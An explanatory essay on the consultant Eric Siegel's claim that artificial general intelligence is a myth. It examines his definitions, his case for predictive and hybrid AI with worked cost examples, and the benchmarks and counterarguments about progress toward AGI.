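# Eric Siegel's argument that artificial general intelligence is a myth

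## Eric Siegel's work and his essays on AGI

Eric Siegel is a machine learning consultant, author and former Columbia University professor. Since 2019 he has argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), software capable of any intellectual task that humans can do, is a myth. In his view, the term "AI" does not refer to any particular technology or goal. He argues that AGI would be a definite goal, but one so remote that research is making no concrete progress toward it. He thinks companies should call the technology they use machine learning and ask how much work it can automate.

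Siegel writes more for managers and investors than for researchers, mostly in the online magazine Big Think, Harvard Business Review and Forbes. In Big Think's 2024 video *Generative AI is not the panacea we've been promised*, he says that artificial intelligence fascinated him as a child in the late 1970s and that he has worked in machine learning since 1991. His doctorate from Columbia University focused on machine learning, he says in Deloitte's interview series *AI Ignition*. According to his Columbia page, he taught the graduate courses in machine learning and AI there and won the Distinguished Faculty award. He later held a professorship in analytics at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business.

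Most of his career, though, has been in business. According to *Eric Siegel CV 2022* (Siegel, 2022), his consulting firm, Prediction Impact, dates to 2003, and its clients have ranged from Fortune 100 companies to small think tanks. Since 2009 he has been executive editor of The Machine Learning Times, a trade publication originally called The Predictive Analytics Times. He founded the Machine Learning Week conferences, where companies present systems they have deployed. He has written two books, *Predictive Analytics: The Power to Predict Who Will Click, Buy, Lie, or Die*, which hundreds of universities have used in courses, and *The AI Playbook: Mastering the Rare Art of Machine Learning Deployment*. He is now cofounder and CEO of Gooder AI, whose software helps data scientists work out the monetary value of a predictive model. Nearly everything he sells or teaches concerns the branch of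 machine learning he calls predictive AI.

### Machine learning, predictive AI and generative AI

In machine learning, a computer finds patterns in data and uses them to predict or generate, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote by hand. For example, a bank that wants to stop card fraud could pay experts to write rules about suspicious amounts and places. With machine learning, it would instead collect several years of transactions, each labeled as fraudulent or legitimate, and have a program look for what distinguishes the fraudulent ones.

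The second approach is supervised learning, in which a program learns from labeled data, meaning examples that already include the right answer. The program starts with a model, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers. It runs the old transactions through the formula, compares the results with the labels, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors. Engineers then test the model on labeled transactions that were not used in training, because a model can fit its training examples well and still do badly on new ones. In Harvard Business Review's *The AI Hype Cycle Is Distracting Companies*, Siegel sums up the procedure as improving measurable performance.

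The finished model gives each new transaction a score, usually a probability, and the bank has to decide how to act on each score. Suppose that blocking an honest payment costs the bank $10 and letting a fraudulent one through costs $190. If *p* is the probability of fraud, blocking is cheaper when 190*p* > 10(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 0.05. The bank should therefore block a payment that is 94 percent likely to be honest. This is why Siegel tells companies not to expect a "highly accurate" crystal ball from machine learning. The model can be wrong about most of the payments it flags and still save money, if its probabilities are sound and the bank sets a sensible threshold.

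Siegel calls this kind of use predictive AI, in which a model scores the likelihood of some outcome to guide many similar decisions. In his examples, a company predicts which customers are about to cancel and offers them a reason to stay, and a railway predicts which train wheel will fail and inspects that one first. He says in the Big Think video that New York's fire department ranks buildings by fire risk to decide where to send inspectors, and a hospital can use the same method to identify patients who need another look before they go home.

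Generative AI is machine learning that produces content such as text, images, and computer code. The best-known kind is the large language model (LLM), the basis of ChatGPT and today's other chatbots and agents. An LLM learns from very large amounts of text, at first mainly by self-supervised learning. The model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the training program compares the prediction with the token that actually comes next, so nobody has to label the data. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. To write, the model produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and predicts again.

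Predictive and generative AI both learn from data and make predictions. Predictive AI produces a score for each case, while generative AI produces content such as a letter or a program. Siegel adds that predictive AI can more often run without human review, and much of his later writing depends on this difference. A bank can let a fraud model act on its own millions of times a day, but a person generally has to check what a generative model has written.

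Siegel's fullest example of predictive AI is the delivery company UPS. Its staff must start planning and loading trucks in the late afternoon or early evening for the next morning's rounds, before some of the packages have arrived. A model estimates the chance of a delivery to each address the next day, and planners provisionally add the likely deliveries to those already known. Some predictions are wrong, but a nearly complete list of deliveries with a few errors leads to better loading than an accurate list with many missing, so the trucks drive fewer miles. Siegel puts the saving at $350 million a year, along with hundreds of thousands of metric tons of emissions. That figure covers both the prediction model and a second system that prescribes driving routes, and he does not say how much the predictions would save alone.

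Siegel writes in Harvard Business Review that most machine learning projects fail to deliver value, and he blames the way companies run them more than the mathematics. The episode notes of his podcast, The Dr. Data Show, link to several Forbes essays on the problem. On 29 June 2024 he wrote that managers need to understand what a project's model predicts, how well it predicts, and what the company will do with the predictions. On 18 November he argued that companies scrap most predictive models because nobody has forecast their worth in profit or savings. A week later he argued that managers as well as data scientists must decide which probabilities trigger action. Gooder AI sells software meant to help forecast a model's financial value. In one example from the podcast, a data scientist uses it to turn a model of missed dental appointments into a business case.

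### The essays, 2019 to 2026

Siegel wrote his essays on AGI alongside this practical writing. Machine Learning Times reprints his Forbes pieces weeks or months after they first appear, so the dates below are those of first publication, as closely as they can be determined from the record.

Siegel began by attacking the term "AI" itself in "Why A.I. is a big fat lie", published in Big Think in 2019. In June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT came out, he made the same complaint to managers in Harvard Business Review. He asked them to label their projects "ML, not AI" because, he argued, the term "AI" promises human-level ability and so contributes to the projects' failure.

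In 2024, Siegel turned from terminology to predictions of AGI. His Forbes essay of 10 April was reprinted on 4 May as Forbes' *Elon Musk Predicts Artificial General Intelligence In 2 Years* (2024). It opens with the uproar over Sam Altman's brief removal as head of OpenAI in November 2023, then turns to Musk's prediction, made the week the essay was published, that AGI would arrive within a year or two. Siegel narrates the same essay on *The Dr. Data Show with Eric Siegel* under the title "Artificial General Intelligence Is Pure Hype". The episode's summary calls the belief in progress toward AGI misguided and reuses a line from the 2023 article, a play on Mark Twain, about exaggerated reports of the human mind's coming obsolescence.

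*The Great AI Myth*, published in Forbes on 29 July 2024, names three fallacies behind the belief that technology is advancing along a single scale of intelligence toward and past the human level. Siegel had first presented the idea in an online course, which he released eight months before the computer scientist Erik Larson published a similarly named book, *The Myth of AI*, in 2021. In his Big Think video, also from 2024, Siegel contrasts the fame of generative AI with what he sees as the neglected value of predictive AI.

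Siegel's 2025 essays followed the news. "Panic Over DeepSeek Exposes AI's Weak Foundation On Hype", listed on Machine Learning Times' *Predictive Analytics* page, responded to the Chinese company whose low-cost model had alarmed investors that January. By the autumn he was criticizing agentic AI, meaning systems, now mostly built on LLMs, that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Machine Learning Times' *Archive for November, 2025* (2025) lists "The Agentic AI Hype Cycle Is Out Of Control — Yet Widely Normalized" and "Our Last Hope Before The AI Bubble Detonates: Taming LLMs". He spent the next year promoting the remedy suggested by the second title.

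He calls that remedy hybrid AI: a predictive model flags the generative outputs most likely to be wrong, and people review those. It was the subject of a Forbes essay of 9 February 2026, and two days later another reported that companies were still adopting predictive AI just as much as generative AI. The three 2026 essays that deal directly with AGI are harder to date to the day:

- Forbes' *The AI Paradox* answers predictions that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic had made at Davos in January, and argues that the more humanlike a system's tasks are, the more human supervision it needs.
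- Forbes' *Incoherent AGI Hype Spurs An Industrywide Pivot To Hybrid AI* objects to the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital's definition of AGI as the ability to figure things out. It grew out of a podcast episode of 3 March, and Machine Learning Times' *Archive for June, 2026* (2026) has the reprint, so the original falls somewhere between.
- Forbes' *AGI Is Infeasible. Instead, Pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* gives a qualified welcome to a paper by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and colleagues, who would replace AGI with the goal of systems that adapt to one task at a time. Siegel and his cohost, Luba Gloukhova, had discussed the paper on the podcast on 5 March.

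Another mid-year piece, *Hybrid AI Emerges To Tame LLMs* in Forbes, reports on companies that have adopted the hybrid approach, including Twilio, Instacart, Salesforce and HP.

Since August 2026 he has published at least two more Forbes essays, and their titles concern predictive AI, not AGI. Machine Learning Times' *Industry News* page lists "Jev Fever: Predictive AI Is Superhot Again" and "Jev AI Will Make You Money – But Exactly How Much?" The company TypeSafe AI launched Jev, an AI model, in mid-September, so both essays came out after that. The programmer Simon Willison explains in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) that Jev reads text as an LLM does, but instead of writing a reply, it returns numbers, such as the probability that a statement is true or a rating on a scale. A company can use it for spam detection or ranking, which are standard jobs for predictive AI.

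Siegel's advice has hardly changed over these seven years. In the Big Think video, he says the antidote to hype is to "focus on concrete value", meaning to name the particular operation that a system will improve and how. The Dr. Data Show still offers to help listeners sniff out "artificial intelligence" malarkey, with the term in scare quotes. His view that human skills are themselves quite specialized predates all of the essays; in the piece on LeCun's paper, he recalls reaching it in 1991, just before he began his doctorate. His vocabulary has loosened, however. In 2023 he asked managers to stop saying "AI", but he now writes of predictive AI and hybrid AI, and "AI" appears in the names of his second book and his company. In the video he treats "predictive AI" and "enterprise machine learning" as the same thing.

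The larger change is in how he talks about language models. He wrote the 2019 essay before ChatGPT existed. By 2023 he was calling the new abilities of generative AI breathtaking, and in the 2024 video he says its seemingly humanlike capability is, in one sense, the most amazing thing he has ever seen. He grants that an LLM has on some level captured the meaning of words and sentences. He finds it more remarkable that a system working word by word gets things right than that it sometimes makes them up. But in the same video he says he does not believe anyone is making progress toward fully replicating humans.

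## Why Siegel says "AI" and "AGI" mislead, and what he would measure instead

In his 2023 Harvard Business Review article, Siegel objects to the word "AI" on engineering grounds. He argues that people who build a device need a way to measure how well it works, or they cannot know whether they are making progress or when they have finished. Anyone who sets out to build "AI" therefore needs a definition they can test their work against. Siegel thinks that only one definition qualifies and that nobody knows how to build what it describes.

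### The definition dilemma

Siegel first considers the more modest definitions of AI. "Computers that do something smart" is circular, since "smart" needs defining as much as "intelligent" does. A list of methods, such as machine learning, speech recognition and hand-written rules, is more informative, but a system can use any of these methods without being intelligent.

Siegel objects to the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Under the test, a machine counts as intelligent if a judge, exchanging text with the machine and with a person, cannot reliably tell which is which. Siegel argues that the standard keeps moving because judges learn to spot the tricks, and that fooling people has little practical use. The test's history suggests a simpler objection, that it is too easy. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, recounts that the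 1960s chatbot Eliza fooled some people with hard-coded rules and stock questions, and that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed a live contest in 2014 while lacking most human mental skills.

The last candidate defines AI by tasks so hard that they have traditionally needed a person, such as driving, playing chess or recognizing faces. Siegel points to the "AI effect", in which people stop seeing a task as a sign of intelligence once a computer can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that AI might as well mean "whatever machines haven't done yet", a definition under which nobody could ever build it.

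The remaining possible meaning of "AI" is AGI, which Siegel accepts would have a strong claim to intelligence. In 2023 he sketched a test for it, in which developers could try the system on a million tasks, from complicated email requests and instructions for a warehouse worker to a one-paragraph brief to run a Fortune 500 company at a profit. But nobody knows if or when a system could pass. So for Siegel, "AI" either means AGI, which is far too much to promise, or means nothing in particular.

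Siegel had already applied this reasoning to the law in a 2019 Big Think essay, where he asked lawmakers not to base regulation on the word "AI". If the word has no settled meaning, nobody can say which software such a rule covers.

The weak premise in Siegel's argument is that the name of a field must itself set a measurable goal. Biologists have never agreed on a definition of "life" or "species", yet they measure a great deal. Siegel's own field is called "machine learning", and that name doesn't specify what a particular model should achieve either. In the fraud example, the bank decides that when it counts the cost of frauds and of blocked payments. His argument is much stronger against a vendor who sells "AI" without saying what the product does than against researchers who use the term as a loose name for their subject.

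The AI effect also supports Siegel's argument less than he wants, because it describes only how people react. A program that beat the world chess champion still did so even if people no longer find it impressive. Worse, a skeptic can use the effect to dismiss any success, by calling whatever a machine has managed to do mechanical after all. Siegel comes close to this when he writes that computers can manage only mechanical, well-specified tasks. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026) that the whole field used to behave this way, redrawing the boundary between human and machine after chess, after Go and after chatbots. The obvious remedy is to choose the test in advance and stick to it.

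### From "unambiguous" to "incoherent"

The dilemma works only if AGI has a clear meaning. In July 2024 Siegel called AGI an "unambiguous yet quixotic" goal in Forbes, but it was already doubtful that the term was unambiguous. Four months earlier the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had written in Science that researchers hotly debated what AGI meant, or whether it meant anything coherent (Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*). OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. By 2023, Kahn notes, the company's contract with Microsoft reportedly defined it as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

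Siegel's own wording then loosened. In late 2025, his Forbes article *Our Last Hope Before The AI Bubble Detonates* defined AGI as computers capable of "almost everything" humans can do. In *The AI Paradox*, his Forbes essay after Davos, he still found AGI easier to define than intelligence, but now called AGI "unmeasurable". He argued that people would have to let a machine try to manage a big company over the long term, or take charge of a child's whole schooling, to find out whether it could. By mid-2026 he was writing in Forbes of AGI's "stubborn incoherence". He argued that as the difficulty of full autonomy becomes apparent, people shift to more subjective definitions, apparently to avoid criticism.

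His example is Sequoia Capital's *2026*, which declares that AGI is already here and defines it as "the ability to figure things out". Siegel replies that this is just another way of saying "capable of reasoning", an old and circular definition of AI. His criticism is fair to the slogan, and *2026*, which was written by investors, disclaims any technical definition. But it does explain that figuring things out takes some baseline knowledge, the ability to reason over it, and the ability to keep trying until an answer emerges. It describes an agent that spends 31 minutes looking for one job candidate, dropping searches that lead nowhere and trying others. It also tracks progress by the length of the tasks that agents can finish, which is close to the measure Siegel prefers.

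Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, is a better example for Siegel. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang how long it would take before an AI system could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Fridman offered this as a definition of AGI, though he admitted it was perhaps a ridiculous one. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." He added that Fridman had not said the company must last. An agent might write a little app that a few billion people paid 50 cents each to use, and then go out of business. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero percent. So by Huang's own estimate, the AGI he says exists could not build Nvidia, and it would presumably fail the Fortune 500 item in Siegel's million-task test.

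The term "AGI" became even looser in September, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era and called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Huang posted that AGI had arrived. *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed the term as irrelevant marketing. Neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, test or threshold, according to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026).

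All this fits Siegel's charge of incoherence. It fits his explanation less well, because while some people have lowered the standard for AGI, others have raised it, and they are hardly avoiding the difficulty. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, which is a higher standard than Siegel's. Agüera y Arcas himself sets a lower one. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator can be superhuman but narrow. The first LLMs were general, though barely articulate, so on his view AGI arrived years ago.

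Public use of "AGI" became looser in 2026, but the term already had rival definitions when Siegel called it unambiguous. He had picked one of the most demanding and treated it as the only one. He still uses the term to mean a "virtual human" that can do whatever people do, but his view of measurement has changed. In 2023 he said AGI was measurable, at least in principle, and that this set it apart from mere "AI". He now calls it unmeasurable, so AGI, like "AI", breaks his engineering rule. That strengthens his case against using the word, but it undercuts his claim that research is making no concrete headway toward AGI, because nobody can show a lack of progress if the remaining distance can't be measured.

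### Definitions that come with tests

Siegel objects that any test for intelligence assesses only a narrow capability. Several groups have tried to get around this by testing many capabilities at once.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as its standard, and an AGI must have mental abilities at least as broad and as strong as that person's. The paper uses a standard psychological model of human abilities to divide intelligence into ten parts, including general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory storage. Each part counts for 10 percent, and a score of 100 percent means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but zero for storing new long-term memories. The equal weights are arbitrary, so the 57 percent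 is only a rough measure of progress. The weights don't affect the threshold for AGI, however, because a system must get full marks on every part. The project's website gives scores only for these two models.

In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a stricter procedure in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The paper also lists ten faculties, including attention, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and social cognition. Evaluators would give the system a wide range of tasks it has not seen before, then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. For each faculty, they would calculate the share of those people the system outperforms. A system above the median on all ten would do at least as well as half the sample on each faculty. This is still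 a plan. The profiles in the paper belong to hypothetical systems, and the researchers say that several faculties still lack good tests.

François Chollet, a machine learning researcher, measures how efficiently a system learns new skills instead of how much it already knows. In his ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, an AI agent explores unfamiliar environments without instructions and has to work out the goal itself. According to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup in September 2026 and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. The gap shows how much a result can depend on the software around the model. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, does not regard even a perfect score as proof of AGI.

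These measures give different answers. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definitions, using sources from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under three others, including those based on psychological testing and on learning efficiency, and could not be decided under the economic definitions without evidence that AI had replaced workers. One person did all the scoring, so others need to check the details. But the explanation is persuasive: the definitions measure different quantities, so better evidence about the systems will not by itself make them agree.

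Siegel is therefore right that "AGI" on its own gives an investor very little information. But he goes too far in claiming that intelligence is simply subjective. Psychologists who study mental testing have a definition of general intelligence, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out, though people arguing about AI have mostly ignored it. A company could make a falsifiable claim by naming one of these psychologists' tests and the score it expects by a given date, but Brockman and Huang did not do that.

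### "Agentic AI" and the autonomy yardstick

Siegel applies a similar test to newer jargon in the Forbes article *Agentic AI Is The New Vaporware* (2025). He writes that a respectable technical term, such as "machine learning" or "autonomous driving", names either a specific method or a new goal. He objects that "agentic AI" refers to no particular method and that its goal, getting machines to do more on their own, is as old as machines. He also objects to crediting software with "agency", which suggests that it has a will and sets its own goals. As evidence that the label overstates the technology, he cites a test by Carnegie Mellon University and Amazon in which LLM systems failed 43 percent of modest web tasks, such as retrieving an article on a given subject from a newspaper's site.

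The point about method has weakened since. Sequoia Capital names two techniques behind agents that work for long stretches. One is reinforcement learning, which here means training a model to stay on track through a long task. The other is a "harness", software that works around the model's known limits, for example by passing its memory from one stage of a job to the next. "Agentic" doesn't name either technique, but the label now has specific techniques behind it. The complaint about goals is also in tension with Siegel's own proposal, because he then made autonomy his measure of how good an AI system is.

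In *The AI Paradox*, Siegel proposes that buyers ask how much work a system can do without human involvement, rather than how intelligent it is. He reasons that machines exist to do things people would otherwise have to do, so the more autonomous a machine is, the more valuable it can be. Autonomy has advantages over "intelligence" as a measure because a manager can count how many cases a system handled alone and how many a person had to fix, and because it applies equally to a fraud model and a chatbot.

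But a model's autonomy depends on the success rate its user requires. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the Astra release, reports that the model can work independently on tasks of about 12 hours at a 50 percent success rate, but only 70 minutes at 80 percent. By this measure, it is about ten times as autonomous for a user who accepts failure half the time as for one who accepts it a fifth of the time. Autonomy also depends on what the owner allows. If a company let a coin toss approve its loans with nobody checking, the coin would be fully autonomous. A useful measure of autonomy has to specify the task, the error rate and the consequences of an error.

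### The AI paradox

Those missing details matter for Siegel's best-known use of his measure, which compares generative and predictive AI. Generative AI seems far more humanlike, but a bank's fraud model runs unsupervised, while people have to check an LLM's drafts. Siegel calls this the AI paradox and concludes that managers should give predictive projects at least as much priority as most generative ones.

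One natural objection is that Siegel compares easy decisions with hard ones. A fraud model answers one narrow question millions of times, and most of its mistakes cost little. In the earlier example, the bank could wrongly block many honest payments at $10 each and still save money overall. An LLM that gives a company strategic advice doesn't have that margin for error. Siegel partly concedes this in Forbes when he says that predictive projects take on functions that are "more forgiving". If so, the difference in autonomy comes largely from the jobs rather than the technology, which mostly resolves the paradox. A fair comparison would give both kinds of system the same job. An LLM could also filter spam unsupervised, for example.

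Some of his examples of full autonomy also include a good deal of human work. He mentions systems that decide which bridge, manhole or restaurant to inspect. No person reviews that choice, but a human inspector still visits the site and judges whether it is safe, so only the scheduling is automated.

Siegel's advice to managers still holds despite these objections. A company that makes millions of small, repetitive decisions may well gain more from automating them than from a chatbot that needs constant checking. But that is a reason to look for tasks where some errors are acceptable, and it is little evidence about the limits of generative AI.

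### Hybrid AI, with numbers

Siegel's remedy is hybrid AI. A predictive model trained on past successes and failures gives each new LLM output a risk score, and people check only the riskiest outputs.

Here is how that could work, with invented numbers. An LLM fills in 10,000 insurance claims and gets 5 percent wrong, which makes 500 errors. A risk model flags 2,000 claims, and these contain 400 of the errors. If reviewers correct all 400, then 100 errors remain among the 8,000 claims that nobody checked, a rate of 1.25 percent. Suppose also that a review costs $10 and an uncorrected error costs $100. The company's options then look like this:

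| Policy | Claims reviewed | Errors left | Error rate among unreviewed claims | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 500 | 5% | $50,000 |
| Review 2,000 at random | 2,000 | about 400 | 5% | $60,000 |
| Review the 2,000 riskiest | 2,000 | 100 | 1.25% | $30,000 |
| Review everything | 10,000 | 0 | none unreviewed | $100,000 |

All of the benefit comes from the risk model's ability to find the errors. Reviewing claims at random costs more than doing nothing, and reviewing everything costs twice as much as the errors. The table's figures are for perfect reviewers, but people who check long runs of mostly correct work tend to miss things, so the real benefit would probably be smaller.

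Siegel's own example, in the Forbes article *How Predictive AI Will Solve GenAI's Deadly Reliability Problem* (2025), is a little more optimistic. He imagines a question-answering system that is wrong 5 percent of the time, and a predictive model that flags 15 percent of its answers, which "might" cut the error rate for customers to 1 percent. Out of 10,000 answers, the 1,500 flagged would have to include 400 of the 500 errors. More than a quarter of the flagged answers would then be wrong, compared with one in twenty overall. Some risk models may be that good, but he offers no evidence of it.

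When he wrote that essay, he had seen little movement toward the idea outside research. By mid-2026 he could describe companies using it. Twilio's customer-service assistant pauses a conversation when it may be about to quote a wrong price or make a promise that can't be kept, and a person then approves the reply or steps in. A data scientist at NextGen Healthcare presented another system, in which an LLM completes insurance claims and a predictive model estimates the chance that each will be denied, so that staff can fix the risky ones before submitting them. Instacart is a looser fit because its model predicts which substitute a shopper will accept when a product is out of stock, which is ordinary predictive AI. Siegel's account in Forbes gives no error rates from before or after any of these systems was introduced.

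Insurance is probably the most favorable case for a risk model, because claims are numerous and alike, and each approval or denial gives the model another labeled example to learn from. A chatbot's wrong answer becomes a labeled example only if somebody notices it. An agent that spends a day on one unusual piece of software gives a risk model few comparable cases to learn from.

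## Whether machine learning is moving toward AGI

Siegel believes that improvements in machine learning, however impressive, do not bring AGI any closer. He therefore expects language models to keep needing supervision for the foreseeable future, which is why he recommends hybrid AI.

### The Great AI Myth and its three fallacies

Siegel uses the term "the Great AI Myth" for the opposing belief, that technology is moving up a single scale of intelligence past the human level. In a 2024 Forbes essay, he blames this belief on three fallacies.

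Siegel takes the term "single solution fallacy" from Richard Heimann, a machine learning executive who wrote *Doing AI*. The fallacy is the idea that one invention could make all human problem-solving unnecessary, so nobody would need to work on climate change or disease separately. Heimann complains that AI's keenest supporters have little interest in well-defined problems. He calls narrow AI "boring" as praise, because boring systems serve customers.

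The "sci-fi AI fallacy" is the mistake of taking science fiction as evidence of what is plausible because much of it has come true. Arthur C. Clarke wrote that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. Siegel argues that AGI's supporters get Clarke's logic backwards, because it doesn't follow that technology can achieve any magic people can imagine. His iPhone reminds him of *Star Trek*, but he doesn't take that as a reason to expect teleportation.

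Both points are fair, but they concern why people find AGI appealing, and people who want it for bad reasons may still be right that it is coming. Siegel himself cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers collectively gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2047, and he doesn't show that their estimate came from films.

The "intelligence spectrum fallacy" matters more because it concerns how to interpret progress in machine learning. It assumes that "better means smarter", so any improvement is a step toward AGI along a spectrum. Siegel quotes Yann LeCun's remark that intelligence "is not a scalar quantity", meaning that no single number can express it. He also quotes a comparison that Daniel Leufer and colleagues credit to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in which expecting progress on narrow tasks to "solve intelligence" is like trying to build a ladder to the moon. In his 2019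 Big Think essay, Siegel criticized a scale drawn by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that runs from a mouse up to the physicist Ed Witten.

Siegel is right that skills need not lie on a single scale, since a program can be far better than people at arithmetic and unable to hold a conversation. But his further claim, that progress in machine learning isn't progress toward human abilities, doesn't follow. Suppose we score a system on every human skill, where *xᵢ* is its score on skill *i* and *hᵢ* is the human level. AGI, in Siegel's sense, requires *xᵢ* to reach *hᵢ* on every skill, so the total shortfall is the sum of max(0, *hᵢ* − *xᵢ*) over all skills. Making a pocket calculator faster doesn't change this sum, because calculators already beat people at arithmetic, but a system that improves at writing and programming while still below the human level reduces it. Adding up different skills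 requires choosing weights, but if several shortfalls shrink and none grows, the total falls whatever positive weights we choose.

The ladder comparison makes a different point. Someone climbing a ladder gets closer to the moon, but no ladder can reach it. Similarly, today's methods might stop improving well before they reach human abilities. Whether they will is a question about the methods, to be settled by evidence about them and not by the shape of intelligence.

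### What it means when scores rise together

The research group Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same AI models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73, where 1 means both rank the models in the same order. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

A related analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, finds that the weighted combination of scores that best explains the variation between models accounts for about half of it. This combination gives positive weight to tests of science, mathematics, programming and games. Human test scores show a similar pattern. According to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, people's scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50,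 and a general factor accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance.

The resemblance is weaker than it looks, because the models come from different years and used very different amounts of computing power. Among children aged 5 to 16, reading ability, long jump distance and shoe size all rise together with age. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its correlations. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart will rank in a similar order on almost any test.

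Still, the correlations show that recent gains have been broad. AlphaGo, by contrast, was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. The correlations don't explain why the gains are broad, because the scores would look much the same in both of the scenarios Epoch AI describes. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability improves and everything else improves with it. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one separately.

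Some evidence supports the contingent world. Claude models once did better on agentic tasks, and worse on vision and advanced mathematics, than their overall level would predict, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding. Rankings still differ by subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but Fable led on software engineering by 167 to 164.

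A contingent world, in which developers have to pay for each improvement, would support LeCun's point about intelligence but not Siegel's claim that there is no headway. The shortfall would still shrink, but only with continued investment. The correlations also don't cover untested skills or show how close models are to people. Two benchmarks could rank every model identically even if all the models failed most of the tasks on both.

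### The data that Siegel thought did not exist

Siegel also made a more technical argument in 2019. He said that supervised learning requires labeled data and that no such data exist for "talking like a person", and he concluded that talking machines were out of reach.

But ordinary text already contains the labels, because each word can serve as the label for the words before it. In the sentence "The trucks leave the depot before dawn," the label for "The" is "trucks", the label for "The trucks" is "leave", and so on up to "dawn". These seven words provide six labeled examples. OpenAI trained its first GPT model this way in 2018, the year before Siegel's essay.

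Siegel was right on one point, because text shows which word comes next but not which answer would help the person asking. Developers did collect examples and ratings from people to turn text predictors into useful assistants, but only after the models had learned the language.

In Machine Learning Times' *Panic Over DeepSeek Exposes AI’s Weak Foundation On Hype*, from 2025, Siegel writes that he spent his first six years in machine learning on language research and "never thought I'd see anything like LLMs during my lifetime". But in Big Think's *Look Past AI Hype*, a lesson from his online course, he says that LLMs are not "a concrete step towards AGI". He expects the difference between what LLMs and people can do to become "increasingly apparent", though he doesn't call AGI theoretically impossible.

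His surprise should make him less confident in his view of AGI, though it doesn't prove him wrong. He had said developers lacked a specific ingredient, and they turned out to have plenty of it. Developers now face a similar shortage of graded practice tasks for agents, and researchers are again looking for ways to do without human labels. In *Towards Internet-Scale Training For Agents*, Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues (2025) used LLMs to invent tasks for 150,000 websites, attempt them as agents, and judge the results. On the less popular sites, people could complete only 40 percent of the tasks written by human annotators, but more than 80 percent of those written by LLMs.

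### The burden of proof

Siegel's 2025 essay on DeepSeek also sets out what evidence would change his mind. He argues that the claim that we are heading toward AGI is extraordinary, so those who make it must supply equally broad evidence. If confirming AGI would take a million varied tasks, success on a representative 10,000 might establish progress toward it. He thinks current benchmarks "don't make a dent". He says an LLM that passes the bar exam is amazing, but the exam was designed for humans. This is a good point, because a person who passes can usually also take a phone message or notice that a client is upset, and nobody should assume the same of a model.

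A sample of 10,000 tasks is more than large enough. If a system passes a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen tasks, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 10,000 tasks, the standard error is at most 0.005, which occurs when *p* is one half. The 95 percent margin is then about twice that, or one percentage point either way. Even 400 tasks would give a margin of about five points.

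A representative sample is hard to get because a random sample has to come from a list, and nobody has a list of everything people can do. "Educate a child" hardly affects the result if it counts as one task, but it may dominate if it counts as 10,000. Even experts who agree to measure only paid work disagree about what to include. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design and quantitative trading. They left out government and real estate because they want to track the fields where advanced models will matter most. That makes sense for their customers, but the benchmark cannot serve as Siegel's cross-section of human abilities.

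A high pass rate would not establish AGI either. A system that could do 99 percent of the million tasks would still fail 10,000 of them, and those might include running the Fortune 500 company.

In the same essay, Siegel says the claim that we're heading toward AGI "could never be proven false". This is hard to reconcile with his test. If systems passed 30 percent of a representative sample this year and in each of the next ten years, most people would conclude that progress had stopped. His complaint does apply to predictions with no date, since a believer can always say that AGI will come later, but many predictions have dates. The deadline in Elon Musk's April 2024 prediction has passed, and by Siegel's definition he was wrong.

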